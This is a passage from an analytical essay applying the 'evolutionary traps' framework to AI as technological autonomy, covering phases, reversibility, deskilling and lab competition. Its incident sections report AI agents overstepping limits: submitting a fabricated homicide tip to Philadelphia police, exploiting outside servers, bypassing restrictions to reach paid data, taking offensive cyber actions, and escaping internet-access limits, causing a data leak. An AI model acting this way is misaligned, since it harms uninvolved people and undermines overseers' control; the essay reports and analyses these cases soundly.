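People could slow the first cycle by choosing remedies with fewer side effects, but as the example of antibiotics showed, they tend to overlook harm that is slow, distant or unmeasured. Even accurate measurements can mislead them. In the early 20th century, power stations needed less and less coal to produce a unit of electricity, which would have looked like steady progress to an engineer who tracked only that figure. But as Creutzig and colleagues recount, the economist Erich Zimmermann noted in the 1930s that this greater efficiency had not saved coal overall. Electricity had become cheaper, so people used more of it.

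A short planning horizon can have the same effect, even if people know all the consequences. Suppose a family has a wet peat field (the figures are invented). It can pump the field and grow grain, which at first earns 8 a year after costs. The pumped land sinks, which makes pumping more expensive and reduces the income by 0.1 every year. Or the family can leave the field wet and graze cattle, which earns 6 a year and stops the sinking. If it switches to grazing later, it still has to pay for the extra pumping required by past sinking. The family knows all this, and every 20 years it chooses whatever will earn most over the next 20.

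| Year of decision | Grain, next 20 years | Switch to grazing, next 20 years | Grazing from the start, next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 120 | 120 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 120 |

Grain comes out 20 ahead every time, because past sinking lowers the income from both options equally. The family earns 320 over the 80 years, but it would have earned 480 by grazing from the start. A family that planned more than 40 years ahead would have chosen grazing at any of these dates.

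The framework's short-termism trap is this problem at the scale of whole societies. Governments and businesses favour fast growth and quick technological fixes, while much of the harm comes later. Forgetting makes this mismatch worse. A grandchild who takes over the farm in year 60 finds a field that earns 2 a year and may never learn that it could have earned 6. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues judge that short-termism makes eight of the other traps worse.

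Van der Leeuw (2019), in *Defining the Challenge*, argues that quick fixes also change the kind of risk a society faces. By dealing with familiar, frequent dangers, people create unknown ones that appear much later. These accumulate until a society can no longer handle them at once. In Rijnland, dikes and dams held back ordinary floods, but when the main dam broke in 1675, the damage was so great that the water authority had to borrow from the cities to repair it. The argument is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can count risks that are still unknown.

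### What the loop diagrams leave out

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues drew their loops as causal loop diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some researchers in system dynamics, the study of how feedback changes systems over time, object that the traps study did not explicitly set out the structure behind each trap. They prefer to start from system archetypes, simple feedback structures that recur in many fields and tend to produce the same behaviour.

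The archetype closest to the first cycle is known as policy resistance, or "fixes that fail". People respond to a problem with a quick fix, which works at first but has delayed side effects that make the problem worse. In a diagram of this, a plus sign means that two things rise and fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls as the other rises. A loop with an odd number of minus signs counteracts change, while any other loop amplifies it. A pumped peat field has one of each:

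- **Quick loop:** more water in the field leads to more pumping (+), which leaves less water (−).
- **Slow loop:** more water leads to more pumping (+), which makes the land sink (+), which brings in more water (+).

The quick loop works within days and the slow one over decades, so pumping looks like a success for a long time.

The same researchers extend this archetype to several crises at once and call the result crisis deferral. The side effects of a fix may set off a crisis elsewhere, which worsens the original problem or makes the fix less effective. Something similar happened in Rijnland, where the decline of grain farming sent workers to the towns, and the towns' demand for fuel turned more land into water. The researchers also warn of a related archetype, shifting the burden, in which relying on a quick fix weakens the ability to deal with the cause.

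Their criticism is only partly fair. The traps study includes diagrams and connects each global trap to a particular step, but it does not do this for the technology traps. Its diagrams also show only positive links, so they cannot show a fix reducing the problem, which is the main reason people keep choosing the fix. The archetype includes this negative link.

But the critics' analysis is incomplete too. They offer their diagrams as illustrations, admit that the signs of some links are uncertain, and leave others to match the fourteen traps with archetypes. An archetype also doesn't show how strong each loop is. If the family's income from grain fell by 0.01 a year instead of 0.1, grazing would take 400 years to catch up in total earnings, and few people would call the pump a mistake.

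### Is technology out of anyone's control?

If each invention creates the need for the next, it can seem that nobody decides anything. Critics may call this technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. Writing about the technosphere is especially open to this criticism because it treats all human-made things as one system, comparable to the atmosphere or the living world.

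Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues estimate in *Delineating the Technosphere* that the technosphere weighs about a trillion tonnes, with roughly half of that in buildings and a third in transport infrastructure. They find that it has grown by more than 3% a year since 1900, doubling about every 20 years. This growth is consistent with a self-reinforcing process, in which machines and roads help people extract and move the materials to build more of them.

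But such growth does not show that people have lost control. Savings also grow exponentially if the owner leaves the interest in the account, but the owner can withdraw it at any time. The total mass is also weak evidence of which technologies people chose to build.

The geologist Peter Haff, who did much to popularise the term "technosphere", wanted it to suggest a geological process that has partly swept humans along. Galbraith and colleagues report that Jonathan Donges, later a co-author of the traps study, saw a problem with how this treats human agency. Galbraith and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the technosphere as useful, non-living objects, which excludes people and their institutions. Creutzig and colleagues instead say that technological systems have their "own networked agency", and in one passage include social institutions in the technosphere. This makes it easy to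 mistake a company's decision for something technology did by itself.

Even so, Creutzig and colleagues see the future as open. In one of their three scenarios, the planet becomes unstable; in another, society is green but inhumane; and in the third, people deliberately direct digital technology towards good ends.

Arthur and Van der Leeuw, whose ideas underlie the innovation loop, are not strict determinists either. Arthur calls technology "self-creating" only in the way that a coral reef builds itself through the activity of small organisms, and only if human activity is taken as given. Arthur adds that if inventions had happened to appear in a different order, the technologies built from them would have been different too. Van der Leeuw rejects the hope of "innovating our way out of trouble", because 250 years of undirected innovation caused the trouble, but wants people to direct innovation,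 not end it. In *Conclusion*, Van der Leeuw (2019) considers it essential to break the feedback loop that has brought Western societies to this point, and is optimistic about this in the long term but pessimistic in the short term.

The innovation loop is therefore best understood as a strong tendency that people can sometimes resist. Rijnland's water authority limited peat digging, and governments phased out CFCs. Resisting is harder in an arms race. A government that sees the danger of the next weapon could decide to stop, but it may build the weapon anyway because it has good reason to fear what will happen if its rivals do not stop.

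## AI as the trap of technological autonomy

People who answer each problem with more technology eventually build machines that act without anyone approving each step. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call the trap that may result "technological autonomy". In their table, they explain that reliance on automation can backfire "if systems become misaligned to human needs". They list AI and robotics as the trap's indicators and permanence as its trapping mechanism. They place it in phase 2–3, between scaling and masking, and describe its trend as growing.

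### A small part of the study

Outside the table, only about half a dozen sentences in the study are about AI. The researchers cite rising investment as a sign of growth, along with new forms of AI such as self-driving cars and generative AI, which produces text, images and code. They count technological autonomy among the four traps that worsen the most other traps. They write that many effects of AI are largely unknown, although other researchers have studied how it can amplify social biases.

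Four cited works support all this: a 2019 article by Davila Delgado and colleagues on the obstacles to using robots in construction, Stanford University's annual survey of AI (the *AI Index 2022*), and two works on bias. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues submitted the study in March 2023 and the journal accepted it that August, before AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) were of much practical use.

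The researchers think AI is probably at an earlier stage than fossil fuels or nuclear weapons because people are already trying to assess and prevent its risks. However, they add that signs of many coming failures may be masked.

The first half of this reason is weak because climate change has had the attention of governments and thousands of scientists for decades, yet the same study puts it in phase 4. The second half is hard to test. If nobody sees much harm from AI, there may be little harm so far (phase 2), or the harm may be hidden (phase 3). The range 2–3 is probably a fair way to express that doubt.

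The Stockholm Resilience Centre made a bolder claim when it publicised the study. Its press release, which appeared in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Uncover 14 Evolutionary Traps Threatening Humanity's Future* (2023), opens with the line "Misaligned AI is not the one you should worry most about (yet)." The assessment does not support this, because a trap's phase describes how far it has closed, not how severe its effects would be. A trap that is still open may even deserve more worry than a closed one, because effort can still keep people out of it.

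### AI against the three criteria

AI easily meets the first criterion, that a trap began as a useful adaptation. Industrial robots and early software cut costs and raised output, and Globaia notes that automated systems are often more accurate than the people they replaced and almost always faster. Stockholm Resilience Centre, the framework's home institute, is enthusiastic about some uses of AI. Its *Responsible AI can help science tackle the planetary crises* (2025) presents an international report on AI in research on climate change and biodiversity loss, which concludes that the world must not miss this opportunity.

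AI as a whole meets the framework's condition that a trap must begin as an adaptation, but some of its applications might not. The framework measures adaptation by human well-being, and a system can save a company money without improving anyone's life. A feed that keeps people scrolling benefited its owner from the start, but it is much less clear that it ever benefited its users. If it never did, it is a harmful product and not a trap in the framework's sense.

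AI meets the second criterion, global harm to well-being, mainly on the basis of hypothesized harms. Biased software has led to unfair treatment, but studies of it cover particular systems in particular places and do not show that well-being has fallen across several continents.

The researchers cite permanence as the trapping mechanism that the third criterion requires, but an invention can last without trapping anyone, as the bicycle has. A trapping mechanism must, once active, make harm harder to escape, and the researchers place AI in a phase where the mechanism is not yet active. Whether it becomes active depends on how hard it would be to undo AI's spread.

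AI met one criterion based on its record and the other two based largely on forecasts. This is consistent with the framework, because the researchers offer the criteria as a way to identify "potential" traps.

### Two meanings of "misaligned"

The word "misaligned" in the definition can be misunderstood because, in AI safety research, it usually describes a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model follows its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to steer a human co-worker. Its researchers look for concrete signs, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change.

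Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues are concerned more broadly with whether the automated systems people rely on serve their needs. A system can work exactly as designed and still fail to meet those needs. For example, in one of the studies they cite on bias, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

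The system was aligned in the technical sense, since it predicted cost, as its designers wanted. The mistake was to treat cost as a sign of need. This is close to what biologists call a trap, in which an animal follows a cue that no longer matches what it needs.

A model can also be misaligned in the technical sense and do little damage to anyone's needs. In an assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic called its models' actions "misaligned" but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid the evidence. However, when Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Those models were overzealous about an assigned task, which is different from having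 aims of their own, so even AI companies use "misaligned" loosely.

Better training might correct a model that pursues the wrong goals, but it would not have helped the patients in Obermeyer's study, because a system that worked exactly as designed would still have predicted costs. Fixing the problem required someone to notice that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

The study's wording is slightly inconsistent. Its table refers to human needs, while the main text describes a risk that the actions of autonomous technology will not align with human goals. A person whose goal is to watch one more video may need to sleep, and a video feed that serves that goal works against that need. "Needs" fits the framework better, because the framework measures harm by well-being. *Evolutionary traps for humanity*, a news article about the study from Søgaard Jørgensen's research programme at the Royal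 Swedish Academy of Sciences, adds to the ambiguity by listing "misaligned artificial intelligence" among the traps without explaining the term. Readers who know the term from AI safety would probably picture a disobedient machine.

### One technology, several entries

AI also bears on two other technology traps, existential technology and disinformation. The study uses nuclear weapons as its indicator for existential technology, and Globaia adds engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons and some of the courses that advanced AI might take. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model it released in November 2026, acknowledges that people could misuse the model to mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The company therefore passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models.

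Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the reach and speed of disinformation to digital technology in general, without singling out AI. Globaia, however, points out that generative AI can now produce false material at almost no cost.

Technological autonomy also overlaps with two other traps. Globaia lists polarising content among the failures of technological autonomy, but in the study, polarisation on social media is the indicator for the loss of local social capital. Globaia also lists data centres, which AI needs to run, under infrastructure lock-in.

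There is a good case for splitting AI up like this instead of giving it a single entry, because its problems need different remedies. When someone uses a model to design a pathogen or write propaganda, the model is doing what a malicious user wants. Refusing such requests, or passing them to a weaker model, is a sensible defence. But that doesn't prevent a model from doing damage nobody asked for, or help an office whose staff have forgotten how to work without their software.

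The drawback is that the indicator for existential technology, the number of nuclear warheads, would not change even if AI made it ten times easier to engineer a dangerous virus. The worst harm that people fear from AI therefore belongs to an entry whose indicator does not measure it. Someone who wants to know how far the danger from AI has advanced will naturally look at the row that mentions AI, which is one of the two least advanced traps in the table.

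The split therefore helps governments choose remedies but may mislead them when they rank dangers. Adding a line that treats AI as a common cause of several traps would fix this without merging the traps.

### The trap phase by phase

Globaia describes technological autonomy phase by phase. It credits the definitions, phases, trends and mechanisms on its page to the study's supplementary material, but mixes them with its own commentary and indicators. The details below may therefore be Globaia's rather than the researchers'.

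In Globaia's account, the trap began with early industrial robots and software, which saved money and made work more productive. In the scaling phase, automated systems spread through markets, logistics, search, transport and, increasingly, research. In the masking phase, people document failures such as biased decisions, invented facts and polarising content, but these rarely change how companies deploy the systems. In the trapping phase, people can no longer switch the systems off, and a misaligned or misused one might do catastrophic damage that people could not correct.

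Globaia gives the current phase as 2–3, like the study, but places its marker for the present at masking (phase 3). It is also inconsistent about what masking is. It illustrates the phase with the *Odyssey*, where King Alcinous boasts of ships that steer themselves and have never yet feared damage or loss. On this reading, masking is a time when the technology works and has not yet failed. But in the study's model, phase 3 begins only when there are signs of harm and people fail to act on them, so a technology that has done no harm so far is still scaling, however dangerous it may become.

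Masking also works differently for AI than for most of the other traps. The study attributes masking mainly to distance, as when a shopper never sees the forest that a rancher cleared. Harm from AI may be invisible even when it happens nearby. A job applicant rejected by a software filter may live a few streets from the employer and never learn that software made the decision, or why. Shorter supply chains would make the rancher's damage easier to see, but the applicant would need an explanation of how the decision was made.

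### Scaling since 2023

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues made their assessment in 2023 and are not responsible for the result of applying their phases to the AI of late 2026.

The evidence for scaling is strong. According to Globaia, investment in AI rose from roughly $5 billion to $176 billion in a decade, or about 43% a year. Globaia does not say which decade, so the figures show the direction of investment better than its current level.

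AI capabilities have grown even faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8%.

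Robotics, the trap's other indicator, shows a similar jump. On a test with simulated robots, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. A simulation leaves out much of what makes real robots unreliable, so this result is weaker evidence than the results from the freelance projects.

Neither score measures scaling directly, because these tests measure what a model can do, not how much people have come to depend on it. Still, ability makes dependence more likely. Hardly anyone would hand a project to an agent that succeeds one time in forty, but many people would try one that succeeds two times in five.

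Failures can also become harder to see as a system becomes more capable, because people check it less as they come to trust it. The next table shows an example with invented numbers. As the agent improves, clients hand over more projects and check a smaller share of the results. In this example, checking a result always reveals any failure in it.

| Share of projects that fail | Projects handed over | Share checked | Failures nobody notices |
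|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 10% | 4,500 |

The agent becomes twelve times less likely to fail, yet the number of unnoticed failures rises from zero to 4,500. This looks like masking, but it isn't necessarily a trap. In the last row, 95,000 projects succeed, so clients as a group still benefit unless an unnoticed failure does more than about 21 times as much harm as a success does good. A wrong dose of medicine could easily do that much harm, but a badly designed logo surely does not.

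### The false police tip and other incidents

In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. The best-known case involved a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that on July 18 the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model came to the police site and filled in the tip form, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders.

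Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds details from the company's report. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

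The tip did no direct damage to the investigation. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter treated it as spam and detectives never saw it. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

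Other cases in the report went further. Anderson describes a model that submitted forms on a second government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Bot Mutiny mentions models that exploited software flaws on outside servers, and others that bypassed restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

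These incidents are some evidence of masking. The police had the false tip but could not tell that an AI had written it, and the company that could have told them took weeks to do so. This happened at a developer that was testing its own model and presumably kept better records than most of its customers do.

Their significance is easy to overstate, though. Eighty-one days is very short compared with the decades in which people overlooked the damage from CFCs. Even if such incidents doubled every six months, about three quarters of all cases to date would still be known after an 81-day delay. Cases that nobody ever finds would hide far more than the delay does, and outsiders cannot count them. Anthropic also acted once it knew, which counts against masking.

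The tip also fits the definition of the trap poorly, because the Philadelphia police were not relying on Claude. They only had a public online form. Their case is closer to pollution, in which one party's activity affects another that has no part in it. If agents become common, many of the people they harm may never have chosen to use one, and the study's one-line definition leaves these people out.

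### What would count as phase 3 or phase 4

The four-phase model does not come with a measuring instrument for AI, but it implies different observations for the later phases.

| Phase | Observations that would place AI there | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, masking | AI does harm in several parts of the world; people find it late, fail to trace it to AI, or know of it and deploy the systems regardless | Some late discoveries; little measurement of harm worldwide |
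| 4, trapping | People conclude that a system does more harm than good and try to withdraw it, but cannot, or find withdrawal so damaging that they give up | No clear case in these incidents |

The evidence for phase 3 would be much stronger if, for example, hospitals in several countries discovered that the same diagnostic software had been missing tumours for years. Independent audits that repeatedly found far more incidents than companies had reported would also support it. Finding and fixing failures quickly would be evidence against it, even if there were many.

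A bank that knows its loan software is faulty but keeps using it because none of its staff can assess a loan any longer would be strong evidence of phase 4. The evidence would be even stronger if a government ordered a harmful system offline and the operators could not comply.

On the present evidence, AI is still scaling and has probably entered masking as well. This is still within the 2–3 range the researchers chose in 2023, but nearer 3, because in some cases now documented, agents acted on the outside world and nobody reacted for weeks. The evidence for this judgement is weakest on global harm. A spam filter stopped the Philadelphia tip, and one company's incidents cannot show how well-being is changing across continents.

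Nothing in these cases suggests phase 4. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and later restored both, according to notices on the page announcing Fable 5. When it was announced, Fable 5 was the most capable model the company had made generally available. So a developer could still withdraw its leading public model from customers, with an apology for the disruption. This was a mild test because customers could use other models in the meantime. Withdrawing every model of that class at once would be harder if organisations had already let go of the people who used to do the work.

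## Whether AI can be reversed once it has spread

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues expect AI to be hard to undo, and the only reason they list is permanence, which depends on how well people store and pass on technical knowledge. They do not cite the loss of skilled staff as a reason.

The Anthropocene traps framework uses nuclear weapons as its model case of a technology that is hard to uninvent. As evidence, it cites *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). This is an odd choice, because MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that people could uninvent nuclear weapons, at least in a qualified sense.

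### Whether people could forget the bomb

Their argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy "in written documents or computer files". Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so it is hard to pass on in writing. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it.

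In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that designing a bomb takes a great deal of tacit knowledge. The physicists of the Manhattan Project did not expect this. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

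In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, yet copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original project. By the 1990s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. If such people died without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention.

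This is a good argument that rebuilding the bomb would take time, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge would be forgotten. Part of the Soviet delay came from the effort of producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, which has little to do with tacit knowledge. Mackenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. But even a delay of a few years would be valuable after disarmament, because it would give other countries time to notice. American intelligence, for example, was able to follow South Africa's small, secret bomb programme in reasonable detail.

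### A trained model is a file

The argument applies poorly to AI models that already exist. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to work out each response. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that open-weight models from China were spreading overseas by July 2026, and that one from the Chinese company Moonshot had started a debate in Silicon Valley about banning them. A ban might keep American companies from using these models openly, but it would not delete the copies already downloaded.

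Even with Fuchs's description, the Soviet designers needed years to acquire the practical skill, whereas someone who downloads a model and has suitable hardware can use its abilities the same day. Nobody can put most of what a model has learned into words, which makes it resemble tacit knowledge, but the model can still be copied. It is therefore an exception to MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that people cannot effectively copy what they cannot formulate, although the argument holds for a bomb designer's judgement.

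Their objection is stronger for new models. Training a leading model takes people who can tell why a training run is going wrong, and presumably they have written down only part of what they know. If every AI laboratory closed for thirty years, the next researchers would have to relearn much of the rest. They would probably relearn it faster than bomb designers could, because they could still use old models to write code and answer technical questions, while a stored warhead is no help in designing a new one.

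### Knowledge, capability and dependence

"Permanence" could refer to the knowledge of how to build AI, the capability to build and run it, or society's dependence on systems already in use. The distinction matters because society can stop depending on a technology that it still knows how to make. Governments ended the use of CFCs, and hardly anyone depends on them now, although chemistry books still explain how to make them and a factory could start producing them again.

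Lasting knowledge alone therefore does not create a trap. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings. Making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling that whole system, and the loss of tacit knowledge is only one part of this. If knowledge were the only lasting thing about AI, governments could still limit its use through the other parts of the system, such as materials and institutions.

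A capability depends on many inputs. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) gives an incomplete list of what a country needs for a nuclear bomb besides the will to build one, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money and a test site. Advanced AI needs chips, electricity, skilled staff and money, and even a leading company can run short. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it needed the computing capacity for existing subscribers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

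Governments can make such shortages worse on purpose. Chinese developers used to get around American export controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), anyone supplying American chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

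That forecast comes from insiders and concerns a rule only a week old, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect. The direction is easier to believe, because Cornelißen also cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its November date for a new model. One reason, according to The Business Times, was that American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

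Both measures slow the arrival of new models but don't affect those people have already downloaded. Even if Moonshot publishes its next model half a year late, every copy of the last one will still work. Running those copies takes hardware, so a long and nearly worldwide chip shortage would eventually reduce their use too, but no government is attempting to create one.

Limits on chips can also weaken with time. In the same week as these reports, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If so, the company can get the same performance from a model between a quarter and three eighths of the size. Such reductions would let developers do more with a fixed number of chips, although a model's size is not the same as the computing power it needs. AI capability can therefore be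 reversed in principle and partly controlled in practice, but each model that developers publish makes this harder.

### What a pause can test

A developer can also choose to stop. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a report that the pause followed several security incidents. In one, an agent training on search tasks found gaps in OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. OpenAI has since described a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

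The pause shows that a leading company can halt its most advanced work for eleven days and then resume it. It hardly tested how much the public depends on AI, because the public was not relying on models still in training, and work at a hospital or tax office would not have been disrupted.

The 35 seconds are also counted from the moment someone gives the order. When Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police, weeks passed before anyone responded, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI's switch also does not work on a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computers.

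### When the people who could do the work have gone

Dependence on AI can make it hard to stop using, even when turning it off is technically easy. A hospital can turn off its diagnostic software in a second, but its patients still need someone to read their scans. Globaia calls automation "economically irreversible" because the human expertise it replaced is gone. This claim is Globaia's own addition to the framework, and it goes further than the evidence so far.

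Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. In these, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted AI and 22.4% a few months afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

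Beginners may be affected as well. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster at the task, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The trial covered only one short exercise, so it cannot show what happens over a career. Neither study shows that the loss is permanent, and the Polish doctors could presumably recover their skill with practice.

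Failing to train beginners is probably the greater danger, because a profession needs experienced members to teach new ones. Suppose a health system has 1,000 specialists who read scans. It adopts AI and stops training new specialists, and 4% of the remaining ones retire each year. If it later has to give up the AI, every four specialists can train one newcomer a year, so their number grows by 21% a year after retirements. (All these figures are invented.)

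| Years of relying on AI | Specialists left | Years needed to rebuild | Work missed meanwhile, in years of full staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 665 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 442 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 294 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

The time needed to rebuild grows by about two years for every ten years of reliance. The amount of missed work grows faster, because rebuilding takes longer and also starts with fewer people. After 30 years of reliance, about seven times as much work is missed as after 10. Real specialists would also get out of practice, and after about 40 years everyone who had trained before the AI arrived would have retired. The health system would then have plenty of textbooks but no teachers, as MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined for bomb designers. Losing this tacit medical knowledge makes AI harder to give up.

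People often lose skills without being worse off. Few sailors can navigate by the stars, and satellite navigation serves them better. Lost skill becomes part of a trap only if the automated system turns out to be harmful and there is no good substitute, whether human skill or another automated system. A hospital with faulty software might buy a better product, but that will not help if the competing products share the same fault, as they may if their developers trained them on similar data.

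### Whether constraints and conflict belong on the list

Permanence is awkward as AI's only trapping mechanism because it exists well before the fourth phase. Researchers published the basic methods for building neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, decades ago, and that knowledge was about as permanent then as it is now. If permanence were enough, the trap would have closed before most people had used AI. Yet Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues place AI no later than masking, the third phase, so something else has to change as AI spreads for the trap to close.

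Constraints, such as a lack of the variety needed to adapt, fit this better. A profession in which nobody can work without AI has lost that variety. The framework already counts money sunk in pipelines and power stations as a constraint on leaving fossil fuels, so it would be strange to leave out workers' dependence on AI. Constraints therefore belong in AI's entry, though as a mechanism that has barely begun to operate. The evidence for it is a handful of early studies.

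The case for adding conflict is stronger, because AI companies describe it themselves. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises an essay in which OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. This is close to conflict in the framework's sense, where nobody wants to move first.

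Agreement on how fast to develop AI has been hard to reach. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* recounts that Anthropic, citing a 186-page risk report, argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary only days before OpenAI slowed down in August 2026. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described how difficult it would be to get all the leading developers to agree on a pace. Their positions have since moved closer. Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by six weeks, though no incident had prompted it to, and its chief executive has called for laws to slow the most advanced AI.

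Companies have an interest in blaming their rivals, since saying "we would stop if they did" gives them an excuse to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back work without a binding agreement, so competition does not rule out restraint. But six weeks is short, and it would be unwise to assume that either company would wait two years on its own.

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues list both conflict and permanence for disinformation. They leave conflict out for existential technology, although they describe that trap as the product of arms races, so the omission may reflect how they filled in the table more than the nature of AI.

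Rivalry between states is harder to classify, because it can restrict AI as well as drive it. The American chip rule came out of competition with China and may halve the rate at which Moonshot releases major models, but it puts no such limit on American companies. If the Chinese government expects to fall further behind, it may also be less willing to accept a worldwide limit on AI that would preserve its disadvantage.

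## How technological autonomy worsens other traps

Rivalry between states affects AI, and AI can make that rivalry worse. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues looked for such effects between every pair of traps and recorded them in a grid they call a heatmap of interactions.

### The matrix and its arithmetic

Each of the fourteen traps could affect the other thirteen, which gives 182 directed pairs, with AI's effect on division counted separately from division's effect on AI. The three authors who had judged the traps' phases scored each pair as dampening, likely dampening, neutral or uncertain, likely amplifying, or amplifying. One trap amplifies another by making it worse and dampens it by making it milder. The scale covers the direction of an effect and how sure the authors were of it, but not its size.

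Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues found a net effect in 87 of 182 pairs (48%), and nearly all were amplifying. The exact split is unclear because the published figures are inconsistent. The main text reports 83 amplifying and 6 dampening pairs, which add up to 89 instead of 87. It also gives 6 out of 87 as 5%, when it is 7%. The abstract reports that 45% of all 182 pairs were amplifying and 3% were dampening. The table compares the printed counts with two possible corrections.

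| Amplifying pairs | Dampening pairs | Total | Shares of the 87 | Shares of the 182 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 6 | 89 | 95% and 7% | 46% and 3% |
| 83 | 4 | 87 | 95% and 5% | 46% and 2% |
| 81 | 6 | 87 | 93% and 7% | 45% and 3% |

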